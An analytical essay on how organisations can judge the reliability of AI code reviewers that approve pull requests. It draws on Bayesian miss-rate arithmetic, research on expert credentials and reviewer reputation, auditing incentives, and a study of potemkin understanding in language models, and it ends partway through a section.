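# Trusting an AI reviewer without human credentials: track record, reputation, accountability and their substitutes

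## What a reviewer's clean report is worth

Code review is the examination of a proposed change to a program before the change goes in. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s, when it took the form of formal, in-person meetings called code inspections. Today it happens mostly in writing, on platforms such as GitHub, where a developer submits the change as a pull request. The project's repository, its shared store of code, can require approval from a set number of reviewers before anyone merges the change. Those approvals have normally come from people. Since 1 September 2026, an administrator can also choose to count approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, towards the required number.

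Copilot's ability to approve pull requests is in public preview and off by default. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now assesses whether the change looks ready, but the assessment alone does not affect merging. An administrator must turn approvals on before they count, and can limit them to chosen file paths. If the author pushes further edits after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a colleague's would.

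Anthropic moved the same way within the year. At the launch of its Code Review tool, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". By November the company had a second tool, Claude Approvals, in beta. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes it as a way for Anthropic's model Claude to approve routine changes wherever a team's written policy allows it.

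The volume of code changes explains much of this. Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The developers whom Dorner and colleagues surveyed spend a median of about three hours a week on review. Copilot already accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Since August it has also reviewed pull requests that bots wrote, including those from GitHub's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

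An organisation that merges on such an approval usually treats it as a clean report, which is a reviewer's statement that it examined something and found no serious defect. Auditors give clean reports on accounts, and radiologists give them on scans. To decide whether to act on the report or pay for another review, the organisation needs some idea of how often clean reports are wrong.

### Why a clean report is harder to check than a finding

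The person who wrote a change can check a reviewer's finding, often within minutes, by opening the line in question. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine, but Code Review flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone, but the fault was obvious once pointed out.

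A clean report contains no findings for the author to check. The author can test it only by repeating the review or by waiting for escaped defects, which are faults that passed review and came to light later. Waiting is slow and undercounts missed faults, because some never surface and others surface months later without anyone tracing them back to the review.

Most figures that vendors report about live use therefore concern findings. Anthropic reported that engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to Copilot's comments and whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging. The usage data in GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026) cover only suggestions that Copilot posted, and the repository statistics GitHub added in November track what developers do with Copilot's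 feedback. None of these records include defects that Copilot missed.

Reviews without findings are common, too. Copilot posts no comment in 29% of its reviews. Code Review reported nothing on 69% of changes under 50 lines and 16% of changes of more than 1,000 lines. To learn how many defects such reviews miss, someone has to run the reviewer on code whose defects are already known. GitHub does this internally, and *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) proposes doing it with an open benchmark.

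An approval can also be worth less than a clean report. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, warns that a rule allowing Claude to approve changes does not itself start a review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change. Teams can prevent this by requiring Code Review to pass before Claude approves. Without that requirement, an approval shows only that the change met the team's policy.

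### The chance that a clean report hides a defect

Three quantities determine how much a clean report is worth. The base rate, b, is the share of items with a serious defect before review. The miss rate, m, is the share of those defective items that the reviewer passes as clean. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags as defective.

Of all items, a fraction b are defective and the reviewer passes m of them, so defective items with a clean report make up bm of the total. The sound items make up 1 − b, and the reviewer passes all of them except the fraction f, which leaves (1 − b)(1 − f). Every clean report belongs to one of these two groups. The share that hide a defect is therefore

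P(defect given clean) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

which is Bayes' theorem applied to review.

Suppose 1,000 changes have a base rate of 10%, and the reviewer has a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 60 of the 100 defective changes and passes 40. It flags 45 of the 900 sound changes and passes 855. Of the 895 changes that get a clean report, 40 are defective, so a clean report lowers the risk of a defect from 10% to about 4.5%. A reviewer with a miss rate of 10% and the same false alarm rate would lower it to about 1.2%.

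If the weaker reviewer, with its 40% miss rate, is given safer material, where only 1% of changes have a serious defect, about 0.4% of its clean reports are wrong. Its record then looks better than that of the reviewer with a quarter of its miss rate, though its reviewing has not changed.

The extreme case is a reviewer that approves everything unread. Its miss rate is 100% and its false alarm rate is zero, so the formula reduces to b, and the risk is the same after the report as before it. On material with a 1% base rate, 99% of this reviewer's approvals would be correct. For the careful reviewer with the 10% miss rate, working on the riskier material, the figure would be 98.8%. A manager who ranked the two by how often their approvals were correct would choose the one that reads nothing.

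This problem arises in AI approval because organisations sensibly start with their safest changes, and Copilot's path restrictions and Anthropic's policy files exist for that purpose. A run of good results on documentation edits is then mostly evidence about those edits. A fairer measure compares the risk of a defect before and after the report. A clean report multiplies the odds of a defect by m / (1 − f), whatever the base rate. The multiplier is 0.42 for the weaker reviewer in the example, 0.11 for the better one, and exactly 1 for the rubber stamp.

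The false alarm rate has little effect on how often a clean report is wrong. If the weaker reviewer never raised a false alarm, 4.3% of its clean reports would still be wrong, instead of 4.5%. False alarms waste developers' time and try their patience, so they are worth reducing, but a reviewer usually does that by commenting only when it is more certain, and then it misses more problems. GitHub says it prefers this approach because "silence is better than noise". Suppose stricter tuning cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% but raised the miss rate from 40% to 50%. Developers would see a quieter, more accurate tool, but the share of its clean reports that were wrong would rise from 4.5% to 5.3%.

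A reader also can't work out the miss rate from a record of findings. In the example, the reviewer flagged 105 changes, 60 of them rightly and 45 wrongly. A batch with 200 defective changes, of which the reviewer missed 140, would produce the same record. In the first case 4.5% of the clean reports are wrong, and in the second nearly 16% are, but examining the 105 flagged changes can't show which case is the real one. Anthropic's figure of less than 1% incorrect findings is good evidence that its findings deserve attention, but it is compatible with almost any miss rate.

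Results after merging are more informative, but they reflect several causes at once. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. A better reviewer could have caused that fall, but so could stronger tests or an author (here mostly Claude itself) that writes fewer defects, which is a change in b. Wang describes AI review as one of six layers of checks, and the revert figures measure the combined effect of all six.

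A single product can also have more than one miss rate. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a setting, available since November 2026, that picks one of three levels of effort according to a change's complexity and risk. Suppose, reusing the figures above, that the lightest level misses 40% of defects and the deepest misses 10%. A clean light review of material with a 1% base rate then leaves a 0.4% risk of a defect, and a clean deep review of material with a 10% base rate leaves a 1.2% risk. This division is reasonable as long as changes are sorted correctly. If a risky change is sent to the light queue by mistake, a clean report leaves a 4.5% risk, more than ten times the risk you would expect from that queue's overall record.

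### When another look pays

No review brings the risk to zero, so at some point the organisation has to stop. A further review pays when

P(defect given clean) × chance that it catches the defect × loss from the defect > cost of the review

If the risk of a remaining error is 4.5%, a second review that costs $100 and would catch half of the remaining errors is worth buying when an error would cause a loss of more than roughly $4,500. The threshold rises to about $17,000 after a clean report from the better reviewer, and to about $47,000 after one from the weaker reviewer on safe material.

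AI lowers the cost of a review. Anthropic's launch announcement put the average price of a Code Review run at $15 to $25, and at $20 the first threshold drops to about $900. But a second reviewer's success on ordinary defects will tend to overstate its success on the defects that remain after one review, because those are the ones the first reviewer could not see. A $20 review that catches one in ten of them costs as much per defect caught as a $100 review that catches half.

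The loss depends heavily on how quickly the team can undo a mistake. The Claude Code team puts new work behind switches that can turn it off without a new release, tries it on Anthropic's own staff first, and then releases it gradually. Each of these steps reduces the loss from a missed defect, and so reduces how much review is worth doing. They help much less with a leak of customer data, which nobody can undo. The size of a change is also a poor guide to the loss, as the one-line authentication fault shows.

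Wang's team applies a version of this rule without dollar figures. It looks for the least human review time that does not raise reverts or incidents, counting both the hours people spend reviewing and the hours they spend repairing what bad code breaks. An automated classifier sorts changes by risk to determine whether each needs zero, one or two human approvers, though some parts of the code always need a person. The approach works well for frequent, moderate faults, which show up quickly in the revert rate, but less well for rare and very expensive ones. A monthly rate gives almost no warning of a fault that occurs once in 50,000 changes, so the team has to estimate the loss directly for changes that could cause one.

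### Trust that matches the reviewer

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people rely on machines such as autopilots. It uses "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do, and it treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. For an organisation that handles thousands of clean reports, the behaviour matters more than the attitude, so calibrated trust here means reliance that matches the reviewer's actual reliability.

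An organisation can rely on a clean report too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills relied too little on automatic controllers, rejecting them and losing much of the benefit. Under the cost rule, both errors lose money. If a defect would cost $50,000, an organisation that accepts the 4.5% risk without a second look saves $100 but takes on about $1,100 in expected losses that the second look would have avoided. If a defect would cost $500, an organisation that insists on the second look spends $100 to avoid about $11 in expected losses.

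Lee and See also call for specificity, meaning that trust should match the system's ability at each function and change when that ability changes. A company-wide rule that "Copilot may approve" does not distinguish between functions, even though the same reviewer may be dependable on test files and poor on concurrency bugs (faults that appear only when several processes run at once). Permission by file path is more specific, but a path only roughly indicates the kind of defect a change might contain.

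### The two jobs of a credential

All of this assumes that the organisation knows the reviewer's miss rate. It almost never knows this for human reviewers and relies instead on credentials, meaning any sign people use to judge a reviewer without checking the work, such as a qualification, seniority or reputation.

A credential helps predict how good a reviewer is and gives the reviewer a reason to be careful. Research on trust has long made this distinction. Lee and See trace it to 1953, when Hovland, Janis and Kelly separated a source's expertise from its motivation to lie, and Lee and See find similar pairs, such as ability and intention, in several later studies. They give the example of engineers, whom people trust more because of the education and regulation behind the role than because of any personal record. The education is mainly evidence of ability, while regulation also supplies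 a motive, because engineers have something to lose if they sign off carelessly.

In terms of the formula, the first job supplies an estimate of m and the second changes m itself. A reviewer with a licence or a good name at stake has a reason to read the four-hundredth line as closely as the first. Skill and care don't always go together, though. An expert with nothing at stake may skim, and an anxious beginner may read every line and still not recognise the fault. Fear of blame can also raise f, because a reviewer who would be blamed severely for a missed defect but not at all for a false alarm is safest flagging anything doubtful.

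In code review, both jobs have rested largely on people knowing one another. Dorner and colleagues write that trust there depends on interpersonal knowledge, shared context and identifiable contributors, and that teams now hand part of the judgement to tools that cannot bear responsibility. They base this on their reading of open-ended answers from 100 developers at five companies and did not measure it, but some of those developers gave legal exposure as a reason to keep a person in the process.

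How well human credentials predict a reviewer's miss rate is an empirical question, and measuring the rate directly would be more reliable anyway. The second function of credentials, giving reviewers a reason to stay careful, is harder to replace. A test on known defects measures the miss rate under test conditions, but it gives nobody a reason to keep the rate that low in routine work, when the queue is long and no one is checking.

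## How organisations judge human reviewers

A manager who appoints a code reviewer, or an editor who picks a journal referee, can rarely redo the review to check how good it was. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, in which someone outside a field has to decide which of its experts to believe. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence the outsider might have: the arguments an expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge (including formal credentials), the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

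Goldman considered a layperson faced with two experts who disagree, such as a juror in a civil trial. An organisation with a single report that found no problems is in a slightly worse position, because nobody is arguing the other side.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Arguments are of limited help to an outsider, who can't check most of what an expert says. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman accepts this as evidence but is wary of speed and smoothness, since a well-coached witness can look better informed than a real expert. A review that reports no problems gives the outsider even less to judge, because a reviewer can approve code by writing "looks good to me" but has to explain what is wrong with it when flagging a bug.

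Agreement between experts counts only if the second might have noticed an error the first made, so a guru and ten devoted followers count as one opinion. Qualifications also rely on the judgement of other experts. If people with demonstrated expertise train or vouch for others, those others probably have it too. This depends on whether the training passes on the particular skill, which researchers can test.

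Evidence about a reviewer's interests is often the easiest kind to get. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap could have arisen without anyone lying, because an interest can bias an honest judgement.

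Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Outsiders who can't judge an expert's answer today can still judge some of the old ones, because some answers become checkable with time. In 2000, only someone who knew astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. If a person keeps getting such answers right, outsiders can conclude that the person knows something about the subject.

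This solution works poorly for clean reports. An eclipse prediction can be checked on the predicted date, but there is no date on which a program change is proven free of defects. Goldman also points out that a doctor who picks the right drug out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. A clean report answers a yes-or-no question, and on safe material even a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. So the reviewer's record on defective items is the part that matters, and it is also the hardest to collect.

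Some philosophers object that using these five kinds of evidence well takes expertise, so the outsider is no better off. The objection has less force inside an organisation, which usually employs somebody who knows the field. A senior engineer can reread a sample of a junior's approvals and check whether she agrees. But that takes nearly as much work as reviewing the changes again, while credentials are attractive because they take almost no effort to read.

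### How well credentials predict good reviews

Researchers have tested whether seniority, an obvious credential for a code reviewer, predicts performance. They hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between them may have been in how readily they flagged code rather than how well they could tell safe code from unsafe. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience, though a very large one would probably have shown up.

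*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) tested whether reviewers' backgrounds predicted the quality of their reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors had scored every review from 1 to 5 for more than fifteen years. Callaham and Tercier surveyed 306 reviewers about their training and careers, then compared the answers with the scores of the 2,856 reviews those reviewers wrote over four years. Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who worked in a university-run hospital did slightly better, and those within ten years of finishing their training did somewhat better than their seniors. Members of research ethics boards did slightly worse than the other reviewers.

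Callaham and Tercier then put all the background facts into one statistical model and measured how well it separated acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn acceptable review above a randomly drawn unacceptable one. A coin toss would score 0.5. The model scored 0.52, and it scored 0.53 at separating excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

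They found only four earlier studies of the question, and none offered editors much help. At the *BMJ*, youth and training in statistics or epidemiology explained just 2% of the variation in review quality, and the time reviewers reported spending did not predict it. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders in the field wrote the weakest reviews and refused the most invitations. The result of a study of 201 internists looks stronger. Reviewers who were under 40, came from a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know the authors' identity had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of the reviewers had all four characteristics, which did not include holding a senior position.

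Credentials can still be useful despite these findings. *Annals* had already stopped using reviewers who regularly scored 1 or 2, and only 7% of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory, so the study included few poor reviewers. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height, for example, strongly affects who becomes a professional basketball player but is a fairly weak guide to who is best among the professionals. A medical degree may likewise separate possible reviewers from hopeless ones and still be useless for choosing among people who all have one.

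Range restriction has also misled research on hiring, which has much more data. For decades, psychologists compared methods of selecting employees by how strongly each method's scores correlated with later job performance. Most studies cover only people who already have the job, so researchers adjusted the correlations upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the adjustment was often far too large. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, scores vary only 60% as much among those hired as among all applicants, and the right correction raises the correlation by 67%. If the employer chose people on some other basis and tested them afterwards, the right correction is usually below 10%. About 80% of the studies were of this second type, but researchers had routinely applied the large correction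 to them.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the new estimates beside those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998:

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter's estimate | Revised estimate | Level exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
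| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.07 is close to zero. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the more experienced of two randomly chosen employees is the better performer about 52% of the time. The higher scorer is the better performer about 61% of the time for a work sample test, in which candidates do a piece of the actual job, and about 64% for a structured interview. These numbers describe overall performance across many occupations, so they apply to reviewers only by analogy. Still, the ordering makes sense. Sackett and colleagues use an old distinction in their field between signs, which are general traits that ought to matter for a job, and samples, which are pieces of behaviour from the job itself. Samples predict performance better on average,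 and years of service are a fairly remote sign.

Experience with the particular code seems to matter more than general experience. In a 2015 study of code review at Microsoft, Amiangshu Bosu, Michaela Greiler and Christian Bird found that reviewers who had worked with a file before made a higher share of useful comments on it. The share also rose sharply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off, which may be one reason total years of experience predict so little. However, the share of useful comments doesn't account for the defects reviewers missed.

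### What earlier reviews predict

If a reviewer's background predicts so little, the natural alternative is to look at their previous reviews. Hospitals do something like this when they supervise newly appointed doctors before letting them practise alone. The method works only if good reviewers continue to review well. After reading Callaham and Tercier's results, García-Doval (2007) asked them whether this is the case in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*.

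Part of the answer already existed. In 1998 Callaham had analysed 4,161 scored reviews by 395 reviewers and attributed about 20% of the variation in scores to the reviewer. The rest came from other sources, such as the manuscript, the editor who gave the score, and chance. One review therefore says little about the person who wrote it, but the noise averages out. If a share r of the variation in single scores belongs to the reviewer, then in the average of n independent scores the share is

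nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0.2, the reviewer accounts for 20% of the variation in a single score, about two thirds of the variation in an average of eight scores, and 83% in an average of twenty. The typical reviewer in the 2007 study had written eight reviews in four years. A journal therefore needs years to form a reasonable opinion of a regular reviewer, and it will never form one of somebody who reviews once a year.

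An editor's score is itself an opinion about the review, and an editor may prefer long and courteous reports. Callaham tested whether these scores reflect how well reviewers find errors, using a fictitious manuscript that contained deliberate flaws. Among the 124 reviewers who received it, the average score for their ordinary reviews had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. This is some of the most useful evidence here because it links editors' judgements of everyday work to something close to a miss rate. The link is loose, though, and a correlation of 0.53 leaves plenty of well-regarded reviewers who overlook a lot.

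Callaham also tried two measures that an organisation could collect without any scoring: how often a reviewer recommends acceptance and how often the recommendation matches the editor's final decision. Both were only weakly related to the editors' scores and to the ability to find flaws, so neither could replace the scores, even though a discriminating reviewer might be expected to accept less and agree with the editor more. A software team that ranked its reviewers by how rarely colleagues overruled them would be using a similar measure.

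In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a reply to García-Doval, Callaham (2007) said that good reviewers on average stay good for many years. But he said a modest proportion get worse, and the journal had retired some who had long been reliable. He and Tercier advised journals to score all reviews routinely. In the reply, he added that editors should look at the scores about once a year and give feedback to reviewers who are doing poorly.

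In a longer study at the same journal, however, 92% of reviewers got worse over time. According to Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010), 84 editors scored nearly 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 people over 14 years. The decline was slow. An average reviewer would have taken 12.5 years to fall by half a point, the smallest change that mattered to editors, and even the fastest decline would have taken 3.2 years. Better-than-average reviewers declined at about half the rate of the others. Old scores are therefore still informative if someone keeps adding new ones.

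The researchers suggested ageing, outdated knowledge and loss of motivation as possible causes. Callaham, commenting under the article, thought motivation was the key issue. He wrote that he still reviewed occasionally but was no longer willing to explain all his concerns and reasoning in as much detail as he once had. Other readers described professors who pass manuscripts to their students and submit the students' reviews almost unchecked. Callaham agreed that this happens, and said his journal asks reviewers to get permission first but very rarely receives such a request. When a student writes the review, its quality counts towards the professor's record at the journal.

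### How a reputation keeps a reviewer careful

A record also gives the reviewer something to lose. Economists worked out the logic for sellers whose customers can't judge quality at the time of purchase, and it carries over to reviewers easily. Suppose an outside reviewer can read a change carefully or skim it, and skimming saves time worth s. The client can't see the difference when the report arrives. Skimming does, however, raise by some amount q the chance that a missed defect will surface and that the client will trace it to the review. If that happens, the client goes elsewhere and the reviewer loses V, the profit they expected from future work. The reviewer does better by reading carefully when

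s < qV

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a client's threat to leave is effective only if the fee exceeds the cost of careful work. If competition drives the fee down to that cost, the reviewer earns no profit on future business and loses nothing when the client leaves. Carl Shapiro explained in 1983 why rivals can't simply offer the same quality for less. Customers won't pay for quality from newcomers who have no reputation, so newcomers have to do good work at a loss until their record is known. The higher fee they earn later is the return on that investment, and a reviewer caught doing careless work forfeits it.

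The weak point is usually q. For example, if 10% of changes are defective, a reviewer who misses 10% of the defective ones when reading carefully and 40% when skimming lets through three more defects per hundred changes by skimming. If the client traces one in ten of those back to the review, q is 0.3%. With $20,000 of future profit at stake, the expected loss from skimming is $60 per review, so a reviewer who saves $80 worth of time by skimming comes out ahead. If the client traced half of the escaped defects, the expected loss would rise to $300 and careful reading would be more profitable.

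Where only 1% of changes are defective, the expected loss is $30 even with the better tracing. Reputation therefore motivates reviewers least where defects are rare, which is also where their attention is most likely to drift. An organisation can raise q by recording who approved each change and investigating escaped defects, which may cost less than paying a higher fee.

Employees care about promotion and future job offers, even though they mostly don't sell their reviews one at a time. Bengt Holmström analysed this motive, known as career concerns, in a 1999 paper. Employers don't know how able a new worker is, so they infer it from results, and the worker tries harder to look able. The incentive depends on how far one more result can shift the employer's opinion. If the employer's first impression carries as much weight as k results, then the nth result moves the estimate by 1/(k + n)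 of the distance between that result and what the employer expected. With k at 4, the first result moves the estimate by a fifth of that distance, and the hundredth by less than one hundredth. By then the employer has mostly settled on an opinion of the worker, so extra care on one more review does little to improve it.

A long record is therefore good evidence of a reviewer's ability but does little to motivate them. Holmström also showed that motivation can last if ability changes over time, because old results go out of date and employers have to keep learning from new ones. Professional liability can sustain it too, since a lawsuit can hurt a famous auditor as badly as an unknown one.

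The data only partly support fading career concerns as an explanation for the long decline at *Annals*. In Holmström's model, the incentive falls fastest at the beginning of a career, but the reviewers at *Annals* deteriorated at rates unrelated to how long they had served. Their reviewing was also unpaid, so they never had much at stake.

### When the party under review hands out the work

One premise of the reputation argument is that the person who chooses the reviewer wants the truth. Goldman gives an example where this is false. An expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly has a financial interest in giving strong testimony for the defence, because her reputation with those lawyers, and a great deal of future business, depend on it.

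Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan examined an entire market of this sort, in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. The state required certain factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers had independent staff repeat the measurements. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violating plants, a miss rate of 88%. At least 56% of their clean reports were wrong.

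The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

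Training and equipment can't explain an improvement of that size, because the experiment changed neither. Most of the old miss rate came from auditors who could have measured correctly but had an incentive not to. The experiment compared the whole package of changes with the old system, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The threat of a repeat measurement might have been enough on its own, or it might have had little effect if factories had still chosen their auditors. An organisation that copies only one change can't assume it will get the 80%.

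Credit rating agencies are the best-known case of a strong reputation failing to keep reviewers careful. A rating is an opinion on whether a borrower will repay, and triple-A, the highest rating, is the closest equivalent to a clean report. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had built their reputations over many decades and had a lot to lose. Yet the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

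Since the 1970s, the issuers of securities had paid for most ratings, and an issuer who disliked one agency's view could go to another. The banks that packaged mortgages brought repeat business, so V was large but depended on keeping the banks happy. q was small and took effect slowly, because while house prices rose, few of the mortgage securities failed and a careless rating looked the same as a careful one. When prices fell, all three agencies turned out to be wrong at once, so investors had no obviously better one to switch to. Regulators had also written ratings into their rules, so many investors needed them whether or not they trusted them. Incentives weren't the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and an honest analyst using those models would have given many of the same ratings.

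Code review has a mild form of the same problem. On many teams, the author of a change picks the reviewer and wants the change merged. A colleague known for quick approvals may get more requests than one known for finding faults, and authors often approve that colleague's changes quickly in return.

### What AI does to a person's record

All of these ways of judging people assume that the person named on the work did it, and that good work is hard to produce without understanding it. AI has weakened both assumptions. Theoretical computer scientists noticed early, because a research paper in their field used to be strong evidence of its author's ability. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) reports that papers done almost entirely by AI tools, comparable in quality to those at the field's major conferences, are becoming more frequent.

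The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of those conferences, changed its rules for 2027 as a result. *Explaining the New Policies* says authors can now make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The organisers feared a flood of mediocre papers and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. The two previous editions had each drawn about 800 submissions. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast, or many more without new rules, and STOC's public list now has 1,665.

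Several of the new rules are meant to tie each paper back to a person. Authors may submit at most five papers each and can no longer stay anonymous, partly because the organisers want them to stand behind their work. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the paper, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in it. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, but they may reject it for a poor talk alone.

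A talk is harder to fake than a text, at least for now. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects the video to confirm that at least one author understands the paper and to add some friction for people who generate papers from a few prompts. He also worries that it will count against non-native English speakers and introduce unconscious bias. Goldman's warning about smooth witnesses applies here too, since fluency on camera depends only partly on understanding.

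University hiring committees have the same difficulty with a candidate's whole record. In *How Will We Judge*, Fortnow (2026) finds most of the usual evidence weaker than before. The number of papers was never a good measure, and AI makes papers easier to write. Papers in the field list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Disclosures of AI use might help, but once committees judge people by them, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Committees still have recommendation letters, but the writers already tend to be as positive as they can be without lying, so readers have to discount the praise. Many letters now seem to come from an AI, which makes the right discount harder to guess.

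Fortnow points readers to a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. They also ask committees to test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands the works, for instance in a talk at the blackboard. The cut-off date implies that a paper from 2024 is better evidence about its author than one from 2027. In Sackett's terms, the group wants committees to rely less on signs and more on samples.

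The same thing is happening to reviewers' records. A detailed review used to show at least that somebody had read the manuscript or the code. STOC now lets its reviewers use AI, but asks them to state how they used it and expects it to support their judgement, not replace it. An editor who scores such a review can't easily tell how much of the score the reviewer earned, and a software team has the same trouble when a colleague approves a change after skimming an AI's comments on it. The professor who passed manuscripts to students was already getting credit for their work, but students have limited time, while a model can draft every review. The blackboard talk doesn't solve this, because it tests whether people can explain their own work. Testing whether reviewers can find faults in someone else's would take something more like Callaham's fictitious manuscript, reviewed without help.

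## Which of these signals an AI model lacks

When the reviewer is a model, the name on the approval accurately identifies who wrote the report, with no concern that a student or chatbot secretly did it. But an organisation learns less from that name than it would from a person's. Qualifications, seniority, past results, reputation and fear of blame are informative because of how people learn, work and earn a living, and much of that doesn't apply to models.

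### What an exam shows

AI developers often publish their models' scores on exams written for people, such as the tests American students take for university credit. An exam covers a tiny fraction of its subject, and the examiner infers from the answers how well the test-taker knows the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why that inference is sound for people and what would make it sound for a model.

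Their example is the haiku. Someone who understands the concept can define it, write one on any topic and tell whether a given poem is one, and nobody could test all of that. Examiners don't need to, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and each produces a pattern of errors. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can catch every misunderstanding people actually have.

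To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible use of it as valid or invalid. Call the correct interpretation f\*, and the set of interpretations that people hold F<sub>h</sub>. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

f in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*

S must also be as small as possible. The implication applies only to interpretations in F<sub>h</sub>. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

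The researchers then tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example of it and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, where guessing would have got half of them wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

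When the researchers also required correct answers to several classification questions, success on further questions rose only modestly. They also asked models to judge their own examples, and scored the contradictions from 0 (none) to 1 (no better than guessing). GPT-4o scored 0.64, while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be almost entirely consistent and still misapply concepts it has defined.

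These failure rates are out of date, since the models come from 2024 and early 2025. The experiment also had no human control group. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they believed nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than showing that people who pass the definition question also pass the rest. Whatever the current rates are, anyone who wants to certify a model with a human exam needs evidence that its mistakes cluster as human mistakes do, and a high score doesn't provide it.

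Asking a developer in an interview to explain SQL injection (an attack that enters database commands through a form field) is a decent test, because people who can explain it can usually spot it. A model's explanation is much weaker evidence that it can do the same. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that results on a random sample of real work are still informative, because a model that gets 95% of the sample right should get about 95% of similar work right. Research on hiring calls the explanation a sign and the work a sample, and the distinction matters more for models than for people.

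### What people infer from a few good answers

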